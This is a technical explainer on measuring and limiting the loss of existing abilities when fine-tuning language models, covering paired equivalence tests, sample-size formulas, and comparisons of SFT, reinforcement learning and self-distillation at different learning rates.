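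Contamination, or test questions or their answers appearing in training data, can distort a before-and-after comparison in either direction. If the tuning data contain test questions, the tuned model's score rises and may hide a real loss. If the pretraining data contained them, the baseline score partly reflects memorised answers, and a later drop may mean that the model has forgotten those answers but kept the skill.

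Searching the training data for exact copies of test prompts is necessary, but it can miss closely related material. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, none of the 480 test prompts appeared word for word in the training data, but at least 81 of the 160 extraction questions concerned the same company and the same section of its filings as some training example. The model may have kept its extraction skill partly because the material was familiar.

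Unpublished questions are the best protection against a model having already seen the test. For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a closed testbed in July 2026 that runs models on unseen data, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks are in image analysis, so developers of text models still have to write their own private questions. Models that can search the web may also look up the answers. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing treats whether to allow internet access during a test as an especially consequential choice.

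### Counting the answers that change

An average score shows only the difference between gains and losses. If a tuned model fails 100 questions it used to get right and passes 100 it used to get wrong, its score doesn't change. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median change in score was 2.2 points, but the median share of answers that switched between right and wrong was 12%. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In the most extreme of these, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers became wrong and 34 became right.

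Harmon and colleagues propose counting the questions a model gets newly wrong after training separately from those it gets newly right. Of $N$ questions, let $b$ be the number the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, and $c$ the number it answered wrongly before and correctly after. Forgetting is $b/N$, the gain is $c/N$, and the change in the average score is $(c-b)/N$. They argue that learning one fact, such as who one president was, doesn't make up for forgetting another.

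On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes come from guessing. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there will be about one lucky one, so the share of lucky answers is the error rate divided by $k-1$. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting that chance alone would produce as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-a_{\text{after}}\big)$$

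where $a$ is accuracy, and subtract it from the observed forgetting. Take a test with four options on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and no answers improve. About 6.7% of the original answers were lucky, and 30% of those would now be wrong, so chance accounts for 2 points and the corrected forgetting is 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, but its formula gives 8%.) Weak models need a larger correction. For a model that scores 40% both before and after, chance alone would turn 12% of all answers from right to wrong.

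The correction is rough. Lucky guesses should be more likely than other answers to be wrong after training, but the correction assumes they aren't, so it subtracts too little. But models also tend to repeat their guesses, which makes it subtract too much. Harmon's team checked it against a stricter count that used only answers on which two runs of the same model agreed, and the two measures were closely correlated.

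They found milder forgetting than much earlier work would suggest. They call forgetting low if it affects under 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

| Training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, worst for culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, moderate for knowledge, high for culture | Large in mathematics and logic |
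| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Low except in written mathematics |
| The same, much data | Varies from low to high | Varies |

In the last group, models trained on a broad mix of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on code or mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning showed no consistent difference. The comparison used released models that also differed in data, size and starting point, so it can't isolate the effect of the training method. Some of the measured forgetting came from answer format, because certain code-trained models put their answers inside Python programs or replied with a number when the question asked for a letter. Using a second model to read the answers recovered some of them, which shrank the worst outlier but didn't change the overall trends.

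Kübler and colleagues argue that changed answers are not damage in themselves. They tested two lower-precision versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. Nearly the same share of answers changed between right and wrong in both versions, 8.7% in the first and 9.0% in the second, but accuracy stayed level in the first and fell by 0.79 points in the second, a clear loss.

The objection is right for interchangeable questions, such as a thousand similar sums, where only the net change matters. It is weaker for facts or API calls that particular users depend on. For those, someone should read the list of newly wrong answers, after removing the ones that also change between two runs of the baseline. Removing them is essential with random sampling, because a model that gets a question right 70% of the time will go from right to wrong between two runs 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), with no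 training in between.

### Why "no significant drop" is not enough

A conventional significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that nothing has changed. If the result is not significant, the model may be unharmed, or the test may be too small to detect the harm, so using fewer questions makes a reassuring result easier to get.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof: it starts from the assumption that the true change is at least as large as a tolerance the developer set in advance, for example 5 points. The usual version runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one against a loss of 5 points or more and one against a gain of 5 points or more, each with a 5% risk of error. This is the same as calculating a 90% confidence interval for the change and checking that all of it lies between −5 and +5. The level is 90% because each end leaves out 5%.

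The interval follows from the counts of changed answers. Using the variance formula that Kübler and colleagues give, the estimated change $\hat\Delta$ and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{c-b}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{b+c}{N}-\hat\Delta^2\right)}$$

and the interval runs 1.645 standard errors either side of $\hat\Delta$. Suppose that after tuning, 50 answers out of 1,000 are newly wrong and 30 newly right. The change is −2.0 points, the standard error is 0.89, and the interval is −3.5 to −0.5. The table compares this with a test of 160 questions that gives almost the same average.

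| Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change | 90% interval | Tolerance of 5 | Tolerance of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 30 | −2.0 | −3.5 to −0.5 | Passes | Fails |
| 160 | 8 | 5 | −1.9 | −5.6 to +1.8 | Fails | Fails |

With 1,000 questions, the developer can conclude that there was a real loss, smaller than 5 points. With 160, the drop is not statistically significant, because a model with no true change would do at least this badly 29% of the time. A report could truthfully say "no significant drop", but that would not show that capability was preserved, since the data are also compatible with a loss of more than 5 points.

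A loss can be statistically detectable and still fall within the tolerance. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, tested whether models did equally well in both languages, with a tolerance of 10 points. All 12 models in the analysis passed, though four showed a detectable difference of at most 4.8 points.

These calculations depend on comparing the two models question by question, which is called pairing. Suppose accuracy in the first example fell from 70% to 68%, and an analyst treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions. The interval would widen to between −5.4 and +1.4 points, and the same data would show neither a loss nor equivalence. Most questions are easy or hard for both models, and pairing removes that shared variation. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring pairing typically makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it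 is. With pairing, they detected a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Their formula works for answers that are either right or wrong. For graded scores, such as a judge's marks out of ten, they recommend a permutation test. The test randomly swaps the "before" and "after" scores within each question, repeats this many times, and counts how often the result is a drop at least as large as the one observed.

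### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance for capability loss should depend on how much harm the loss would do in use, and it may differ between tasks. There is no formula for it. If a model is 95% accurate on a task, losing 5 points doubles its errors. That could be ruinous for a system that routes payments but unimportant for one that suggests film titles.

When the practical effect of a capability loss is hard to state, the variation in human judgements can help the developer choose a tolerance. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set its tolerance at 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because annotators typically disagree by more than that. It also reported results for 5 and 7 points for readers with other standards. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used 5 points, or 8 questions out of 160, which its author acknowledges was a personal judgement. Such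 a choice is defensible if the developer makes it before seeing the results.

A developer who worries only about losses can drop the upper limit and require that the lower end of the interval stay above the tolerance. A large improvement would then pass the test.

### How many questions and training runs

The number of questions depends on the tolerance $m$ and on $p$, the share of answers that change between right and wrong. For an 80% chance of passing a model that has truly lost nothing, Singh's formula comes to

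$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,p}{m^2}$$

with both quantities as fractions. Halving the tolerance means four times as many questions.

| Answers that change | Tolerance of 2 points | Tolerance of 3 points | Tolerance of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 620 | 275 | 100 |
| 8% | 1,240 | 550 | 200 |
| 20% | 3,090 | 1,370 | 495 |

Singh presents the formula as a guide for two-sided equivalence tests, but the 80% holds only for the one-sided test against a loss. A two-sided test can fail at either end, so with these numbers an unchanged model would pass only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 39% more questions.

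A benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions it needs. In Singh's data, a tolerance of 2 points required 2,164 questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only 749 on GPQA, which is harder. MMLU needed more because compression changed 14% of its answers, compared with about 5% on GPQA. Tuning may well change more answers than compression does, so a developer should estimate $p$, the share of answers that change, from a short pilot run on their own model.

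All these figures assume that the true change is zero. If there is a small real loss, the gap between that loss and the tolerance takes the place of $m$. With a true loss of 2 points, a tolerance of 3 and 8% of answers changing, an 80% chance of passing requires about 4,900 questions. A developer who expects some loss should allow for this at the start rather than widen the tolerance after a failed test.

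Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results never change. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro with some randomness, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions still contained 89% of the changes caused by one low-precision version. This shortcut is riskier for tuning, because it drops questions that the original model always gets right, which is where erased knowledge would show up. The same number of lost answers is also a larger percentage of a smaller test, so the tolerance has to be adjusted.

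Asking each question several times reduces one part of the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of a model's answers, from data noise, which comes from having a limited set of questions. If a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ before tuning and $q_i$ after, and each model answers every question $K$ times, the variance of the measured change is

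$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q_i-p_i) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)+q_i(1-q_i)\big]}{K}\right)$$

The first term is data noise, which only more questions can reduce. The second is prediction noise, which shrinks as $K$ grows. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly both before and after tuning, the measured change has a standard error of 2.9 points with one answer per question and 1.0 with eight.

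Training also adds randomness. The random seed, a number that sets such things as the order of the training examples, can noticeably alter the finished model. One run is enough if the developer will release that exact model, but judging a training recipe requires several. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* found a spread between runs of 2.3 points on extraction. With that spread, three runs give a 90% interval of ±3.8 points around the average, and eight give ±1.5.

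Testing many abilities at once makes it even harder for an unharmed model to pass. An unharmed model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests will pass all ten only 11% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 98% chance on each. Pooling all the questions into one test makes it easier to detect a small loss that affects every task, but can hide a large loss in one of them. To catch such a loss, Kübler and colleagues add a test based on the largest drop on any single task, corrected for having picked the largest.

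Anyone who uses these questions to choose among checkpoints, weighing gains against losses, needs a fresh set for the final test, because the chosen checkpoint's score on the first set will be partly due to luck.

Official guidance now covers part of how to design this test. NIST's 2026 publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks may misstate uncertainty and mix up different notions of performance. NIST has also drafted guidance on running benchmarks, which its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says was open for comment until March 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors with benchmark scores. Error bars on individual scores don't test the difference between them, so a developer also needs the paired results.

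### The full procedure on a small model

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* applied nearly all of these steps to DPO. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, already fine-tuned on synthetic examples about financial filings. The author trained it eight times with different seeds and tested each result on 160 questions per task, with a tolerance of 5 points. For a task to pass, two 90% intervals had to lie within the tolerance, one reflecting variation between training runs and the other variation between questions. Its score also had to change by no more than 5 points in at least seven of the eight runs.

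| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

Extraction passed, and routing failed by a wide margin. The JSON result shows why both intervals matter. The interval based only on variation between runs put the loss safely under 5 points. But the eight runs tended to fail on the same questions, and five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 lost answers. Another set of 160 questions might contain more like those five, and the interval that allows for this includes losses slightly above 5 points. The test therefore did not show that JSON capability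 was preserved, although the average loss was small. In most of the lost answers, the model chose the right tool but gave it the wrong stock symbol.

A single run would have shown that something was badly wrong, but it would have given a poor estimate of the routing loss, which ranged from 16.9 to 45.0 points across the eight seeds.

The author fixed the tasks, the tolerance and the pass conditions before six of the eight runs. The other two runs repeated pilots whose results were already known, and excluding them changes none of the verdicts. No outside party confirmed when the plan was written, because the repository became public only later.

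The findings are narrow. They come from one model with 4 billion parameters and three tasks with strict output formats. The preference data were synthetic, and the rejected answers were easy to tell from the preferred ones. LoRA trained only 0.034% of the parameters, and the training objective included an extra term that kept the preferred answers likely. The experiment had no run without that term, so it's unclear whether the term limited the damage. The baseline was the fine-tuned model, so the table doesn't include anything lost in the earlier fine-tuning.

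## Choosing the training method and learning rate

Lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, often lets supervised fine-tuning (SFT) preserve nearly as much of a model's old abilities as reinforcement learning does. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reported that reinforcement learning damaged those abilities much less than SFT, and concluded that this was because the model learns from its own answers. In later experiments, much of the difference came from the learning rate.

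### Reinforcement learning and SFT compared

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. In the SFT runs, the model learned to imitate worked answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO on the same prompts, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. The paper measured forgetting on six benchmarks of unrelated skills, such as common sense and coding.

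Testing at a single setting could favour one method, so the team trained dozens of models at different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per update). They then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between the new task and the old benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as the new one rose. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large drops in the old scores. The SFT trade-off on chemistry was the same for Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, so the larger size didn't help.

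*Retaining by Doing* (2026) found the same pattern in four Qwen and Llama models. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained each on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Their SFT models imitated correct answers from the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives score changes in points for the two bigger models. "Elsewhere" is the average change over the other tasks, which include mathematics and two safety tests.

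| Model and new task | SFT, new task | SFT, elsewhere | GRPO, new task | GRPO, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

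SFT taught instruction following better, by about 7 points in both models, but everywhere else its losses were out of proportion to its gains. It also damaged ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat answers with GPT-4's, Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after reinforcement learning on Countdown and none after SFT on Countdown. It seems more likely that the model was treating every request as a number puzzle than that it had forgotten how to converse, though the score is consistent with either.

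### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for one quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They settled on the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the tuned model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

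One possible predictor of forgetting is the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, averaged over the original model's answers. The usual KL penalty averages over the tuned model's answers instead. The divergence rises steeply when tuning makes the original model's common answers unlikely. If it does predict forgetting, a developer could estimate the loss of old abilities without testing them.

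Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the team also built a toy version. A small network learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all right answers for a picture of a 4. The team then trained the network further on digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the same curve fitted both methods. Changes in the weights explained 58% at best. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%, and the team attributes the weaker fit to measurement noise.

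The toy task also allowed a more direct test. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. Raising every even digit to 20% makes the network always right and moves it 0.11 nats, measured in the usual direction. Labelling every even digit "0" is equally accurate but moves it 1.71 nats. One of the team's SFT runs used arbitrary labels like these. When they instead computed and used the labels that moved the network least, SFT kept more of the clothing skill than reinforcement learning did.

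In the toy task, the training data determined how much the network forgot, and the algorithm mattered only by affecting what data the network trained on. The team could compute ideal labels because the network had only ten possible answers. They had no equivalent labels for a language model, so nobody has shown that SFT on ideal data would beat reinforcement learning there.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. That isn't directly comparable with 71%, which comes from a fitted curve. After knowledge training, one version of Llama 1B had a divergence of 39 and had lost 34.6 points elsewhere, while another had a divergence of 48 and had lost 28.9. After Countdown training, a divergence of 797 came with a loss of 25.3 points.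 KL divergence separated reinforcement learning from SFT well enough, but it ranked SFT runs poorly, and the same value corresponded to different amounts of forgetting on different tasks.

### Why a model's own answers might protect it

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in several ways, and both teams tried to isolate the one that reduces forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on chemistry with a simple on-policy method that reinforces correct answers and ignores wrong ones. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while an off-policy method that also made wrong answers less likely caused about as much as SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and the trade-off barely changed except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Both results suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it uses on-policy data.

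The training answers can come from a slightly earlier version of the model. When Chen's team had a model write answers once, before training, and then ran SFT on the correct ones, forgetting was still severe. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and the new-task score matched or beat that of ordinary SFT. This takes much less compute than generating answers at every update, and it requires a way to check answers but no reinforcement learning software.

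The usual theory describes reinforcement learning as "mode-seeking". SFT averages over the target's answers, so it heavily penalises the model for giving any of them little probability. On-policy training averages over the model's own answers, so it penalises the model for giving answers the target would not. A model trained this way can concentrate on one cluster of good answers (a mode) and miss others. This suggests that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting, by replacing the old cluster with the new one. Chen's team simulated a single bell curve that had to move from old answers to new, and reinforcement learning did forget slightly more than SFT. When the simulated model had two curves, one for old behaviour and one free to move, the on-policy objective shifted the free curve and left the other almost unchanged, while SFT drew probability away from the old curve to cover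 the new answers. The on-policy objective protected the old behaviour less as the new target moved further away.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked this two-mode model out exactly. In its simplest form, old and new answers don't overlap, and the model already has the right distribution within each group. All it can change is $s$, the share of probability on old answers, and the ideal share is $s^*$. Each method then minimises a KL divergence that depends only on these shares:

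$$\text{SFT on new examples:}\quad -\log(1-s)$$

$$\text{On-policy objective:}\quad s\,\log\frac{s}{s^*}\;+\;(1-s)\,\log\frac{1-s}{1-s^*}$$

With an ideal share of 75%, the two penalties in nats are as follows.

| Share left on old answers | SFT on new examples | On-policy objective |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0% | 0 | 1.39 |

The optimum for SFT is a model that drops the old answers completely, since none of the training examples contain them, while the optimum for the on-policy objective keeps them at 75%.

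But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the comparison is uneven, because one objective's target contains only new behaviour while the other's is a mixture that already includes the old. Training towards a target that is 75% old behaviour will naturally preserve that behaviour. In practice, the old share would have to come from a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *RL's Razor* used no such penalty, so its experiments lacked what protects old behaviour in the theory meant to explain them. Chen's team also found that the penalty made little difference.

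The two-mode model also has no prompts. A real language model gets chemistry questions and translation requests as separate prompts, so giving more probability to chemistry answers on a chemistry question doesn't take any away from French translations. Old skills get worse because both tasks use the same weights, and the theory doesn't include shared weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues give an argument that doesn't need the mixture. If a model samples answers and keeps only the correct ones, the resulting distribution is the closest to the original, in KL divergence, of all distributions that are always correct. They prove that repeating this step leads to the closest model that is always correct, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. This explains why reinforcement learning would change a model less on the new task. It doesn't explain why a small change on that task should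 preserve other skills, and they say they have no mechanism for that.

### Where the KL explanation breaks down

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a larger KL divergence from the original model does not always mean more forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on chemistry questions with SFT and then continued with reinforcement learning. The final model had a larger KL divergence than the SFT model but retained old abilities better. Their alternative explanation is that reinforcement learning preserves a model's internal circuits. Of the 297 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model relied on, the reinforcement learning model still used about 68% and the SFT model 52%.

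This result fits poorly with the KL account but doesn't refute it. The study measured divergence on the old benchmarks, whereas *RL's Razor* makes its claim about the new task. The reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so it had more training in total and might be expected to diverge further. The team used chemistry questions to find the heads, so the fact that those heads stayed in use is only indirect evidence about coding or common sense. All of this evidence comes from one small model.

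*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a reason to expect exceptions. It proves a limit on how much performance on an old task can drop, but the limit depends on KL divergence measured on that old task. A small divergence on new prompts therefore limits the loss on old tasks only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough.

Even if KL divergence from the original model predicts forgetting well, penalising it may not prevent forgetting. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) describes SFT runs on Qwen3 8B with a KL penalty at three strengths. The weak penalty left forgetting about the same, and stronger ones could slow learning without restoring the old abilities. The penalty uses KL divergence in the usual direction, so it isn't quite the quantity in *RL's Razor*, but a developer who hopes to prevent forgetting in SFT by adding a KL term should test it first.

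The advantage of reinforcement learning in preserving earlier abilities also depends on the new task. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Domain Gap*, compared how much of a learned ability survives further training with GRPO or SFT. When the further training was on mathematics, the two methods preserved similar shares, with GRPO at about 50%. When it was on summarisation, GRPO's advantage over SFT was 22.7 points larger than on mathematics. A comparison based on one new task could therefore be misleading about how the methods compare in general.

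### How much comes from the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that badly chosen settings account for much of SFT's poor reputation. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to call software tools, using data from a later paper by Shenfeld's group. One SFT run used a learning rate of 5e-5 and a batch size of 64, and a second used a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16. The second run scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the average of six older benchmarks.

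The aggressive run's 1.03-point lead on the tool-use test amounts to one question out of 97. It scored 30 points lower on IFEval (40.1% against 69.9%) and 14 points lower on a coding test. On MMLU the two runs were about a point apart, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice knowledge would probably have picked the damaged model.

Joshi's team then repeated Chen's experiments on two Llama models. Each cell in the table gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

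| Model and new task | SFT, high rate and large batch | SFT, lower rate and smaller batch | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

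In the first row, a 33-point loss disappeared and the model also learned more. This suggests that training on off-policy data doesn't have to cause severe forgetting. But GRPO still has an advantage. On the 8B model's instruction task, it learned more than gentle SFT while forgetting about as much, and on the 1B model it forgot less in both comparisons.

Chen and colleagues had tested a lower rate themselves. SFT on the model's own initial answers caused less forgetting at 1e-5 than at 1e-4, but it never reached the same new-task score, even after ten passes through the data. Batch size may account for part of the disagreement. With 12,000 examples, a batch of 128 gives 94 updates per pass and a batch of 16 gives 750, so a model trained at a low rate takes many more steps with the smaller batch. The original settings are also unclear. Chen's paper lists a rate of 5e-6 for the 8B model, but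 Joshi's team took an SFT rate of 5e-5 from the training script that Chen's team released. Reruns at 5e-5 reproduced the heavy forgetting.

The results in *RL's Razor* are harder to explain by learning rate, because its sweep of settings already included a rate of 1e-5 with batches of 16. The chemistry results also conflict. Shenfeld's team found that SFT had to give up a lot of performance on other tasks to reach high accuracy, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. Joshi's 7B model gained 34.6 points on chemistry and lost an average of 1.4 elsewhere. Joshi's team also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting that Shenfeld's group reported in the later paper, and doesn't know why. So the learning rate explains much of the reported gap, but probably not all of it.

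### Self-distillation fine-tuning

That later paper introduced a way to get on-policy training out of demonstrations alone. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call it self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). It uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the question. The teacher sees the question and a worked example, along with an instruction to answer in its own words. The student writes an answer, and at each token the training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's and moves the student towards them:

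$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y^*$ is the demonstration and $\hat y_{<t}$ is the text the student has generated so far. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student therefore learns from the demonstration while training on its own text, and the method needs no reward.

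This works only if the model can make good use of an example in its prompt. On the tool-use data, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of tasks without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model (0.68 nats) than a model trained by ordinary SFT did (1.26 nats). *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) derives that a mismatched teacher causes extra forgetting, but it assumes that KL divergence predicts forgetting. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proposes that self-distillation helps because it changes a few steps of a solution, while SFT overwrites old solutions that conflict with the new ones.

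Shenfeld and colleagues report that SDFT learns more than SFT and forgets much less. Joshi and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods before comparing them, and added questions from the US bar exam. Their average for old abilities covers nine areas, including safety. The figures are in points and are for the 7B model.

| New task | Method | Gain | Average loss elsewhere | Gain minus loss |
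|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 33.2 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 33.8 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 26.4 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 21.3 |

SFT and SDFT gave similar results on chemistry and tool use, although SDFT forgot more on chemistry. On the bar exam, SFT learned less than SDFT and lost almost twice as much. Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, fell 19 points, compared with 2 for SDFT. Both methods lost about 23 points on IFEval. Many of the bar-exam test questions were rewordings of training questions, so both methods' gains are partly recall. The pattern was the same with the 14B model, where SFT gained 19.9 points and lost 5.3, while SDFT gained 24.6 and lost 3.0.

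As the learning rate rose, forgetting also went from mild to catastrophic more gradually with SDFT than with SFT, so a poorly chosen rate did less harm. But SDFT took about 1.9 times as much computation to train, because the student model has to generate answers, and it has one more setting to tune.

If a developer has only demonstrations, SFT at a low learning rate is a sensible first attempt, and SDFT is worth the extra compute if the model still loses too much capability. If a program can check the answers and the model already gets some right, reinforcement learning is the safer choice for preserving existing abilities, especially in a very small model.

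### Choosing the learning rate and checkpoint

Joshi's results are evidence against the common habit of picking whichever run scores best on the new task. On chemistry, that rule would have gained SFT another 2.2 points but lost 7.1 elsewhere. On the bar exam, it would have gained SDFT 0.1 points but lost 3.1 elsewhere.

Joshi and colleagues propose two replacements. Let $\Delta_{\text{new}}(\lambda)$ be the change on the new task under settings $\lambda$, and $\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda)$ the average change on the old benchmarks. The first rule maximises their sum:

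$$\max_{\lambda}\;\Delta_{\text{new}}(\lambda)+\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda)$$

The second sets a forgetting budget $\epsilon$ and takes the largest gain that fits within it:

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\Delta_{\text{new}}(\lambda)\quad\text{subject to}\quad -\Delta_{\text{old}}(\lambda)\le\epsilon$$

The sum is convenient, but it treats a point of average loss as equal to a point of gain, and it can hide a large loss in one area. In the bar-exam run, SFT lost 23 points on IFEval, but this lowered the sum by only 2.5. Even the chemistry run, whose average loss was 1.4, lost 9 points on IFEval, which a 6-point improvement in coding partly offset in the average. A developer who needs a particular ability should set a separate limit on how much of it can be lost.

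A fixed limit on capability loss suits a product with a known tolerance, but the result can depend heavily on the exact limit. On the bar exam, raising the limit from 2 points to 3 increased the largest gain SDFT could make from 8.6 points to 18.5, while SFT's stayed at 7.3. It's worth plotting gain against loss for all the runs before choosing a limit, provided that the final test uses fresh questions and the tolerance set for it stays fixed.

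Joshi's full search covered seven learning rates from 5e-6 to 1e-4 and three batch sizes, or 21 runs for each task. A shortcut needed only four runs. It starts with the smallest batch, 16, and the middle rate, 3e-5. If the old abilities drop by more than 2 points, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. Each result halves the remaining range, so three runs are enough to search the seven rates. The developer then takes the run with the best sum and tries the next larger batch at the same rate. If the sum improves, the search continues with the larger batch. Otherwise, it stops.

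This shortcut, when applied afterwards to the results of the full search, found the best SFT setting for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, its setting fell 2.7 points short of the best sum, which came with a loss of 9.9, because the shortcut rejects losses above 2. Many developers would accept the lower sum to avoid the larger loss.

Small batches are the first choice because, at low learning rates, models trained with a batch size of 16 generally learned at least as much as those trained with larger batches, and forgot no more. A third pass through the data added a little to the gain, but the total still fell short of what a higher learning rate achieved. Stopping early doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting, which began early in training.

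Testing every candidate on all nine areas takes a lot of compute, but the losses tended to rise and fall together, so a few benchmarks can stand in for the rest. The team tried all 84 sets of three benchmarks on the chemistry runs and found 23 that led to the same choices as the full suite. They picked the set of MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, to cover knowledge, reasoning and safety. That set also led to the same choices as the full suite on tool use and the bar exam, for both SFT and SDFT. Using any of the other 22 sets lowered the sum by at most 1.4 points.

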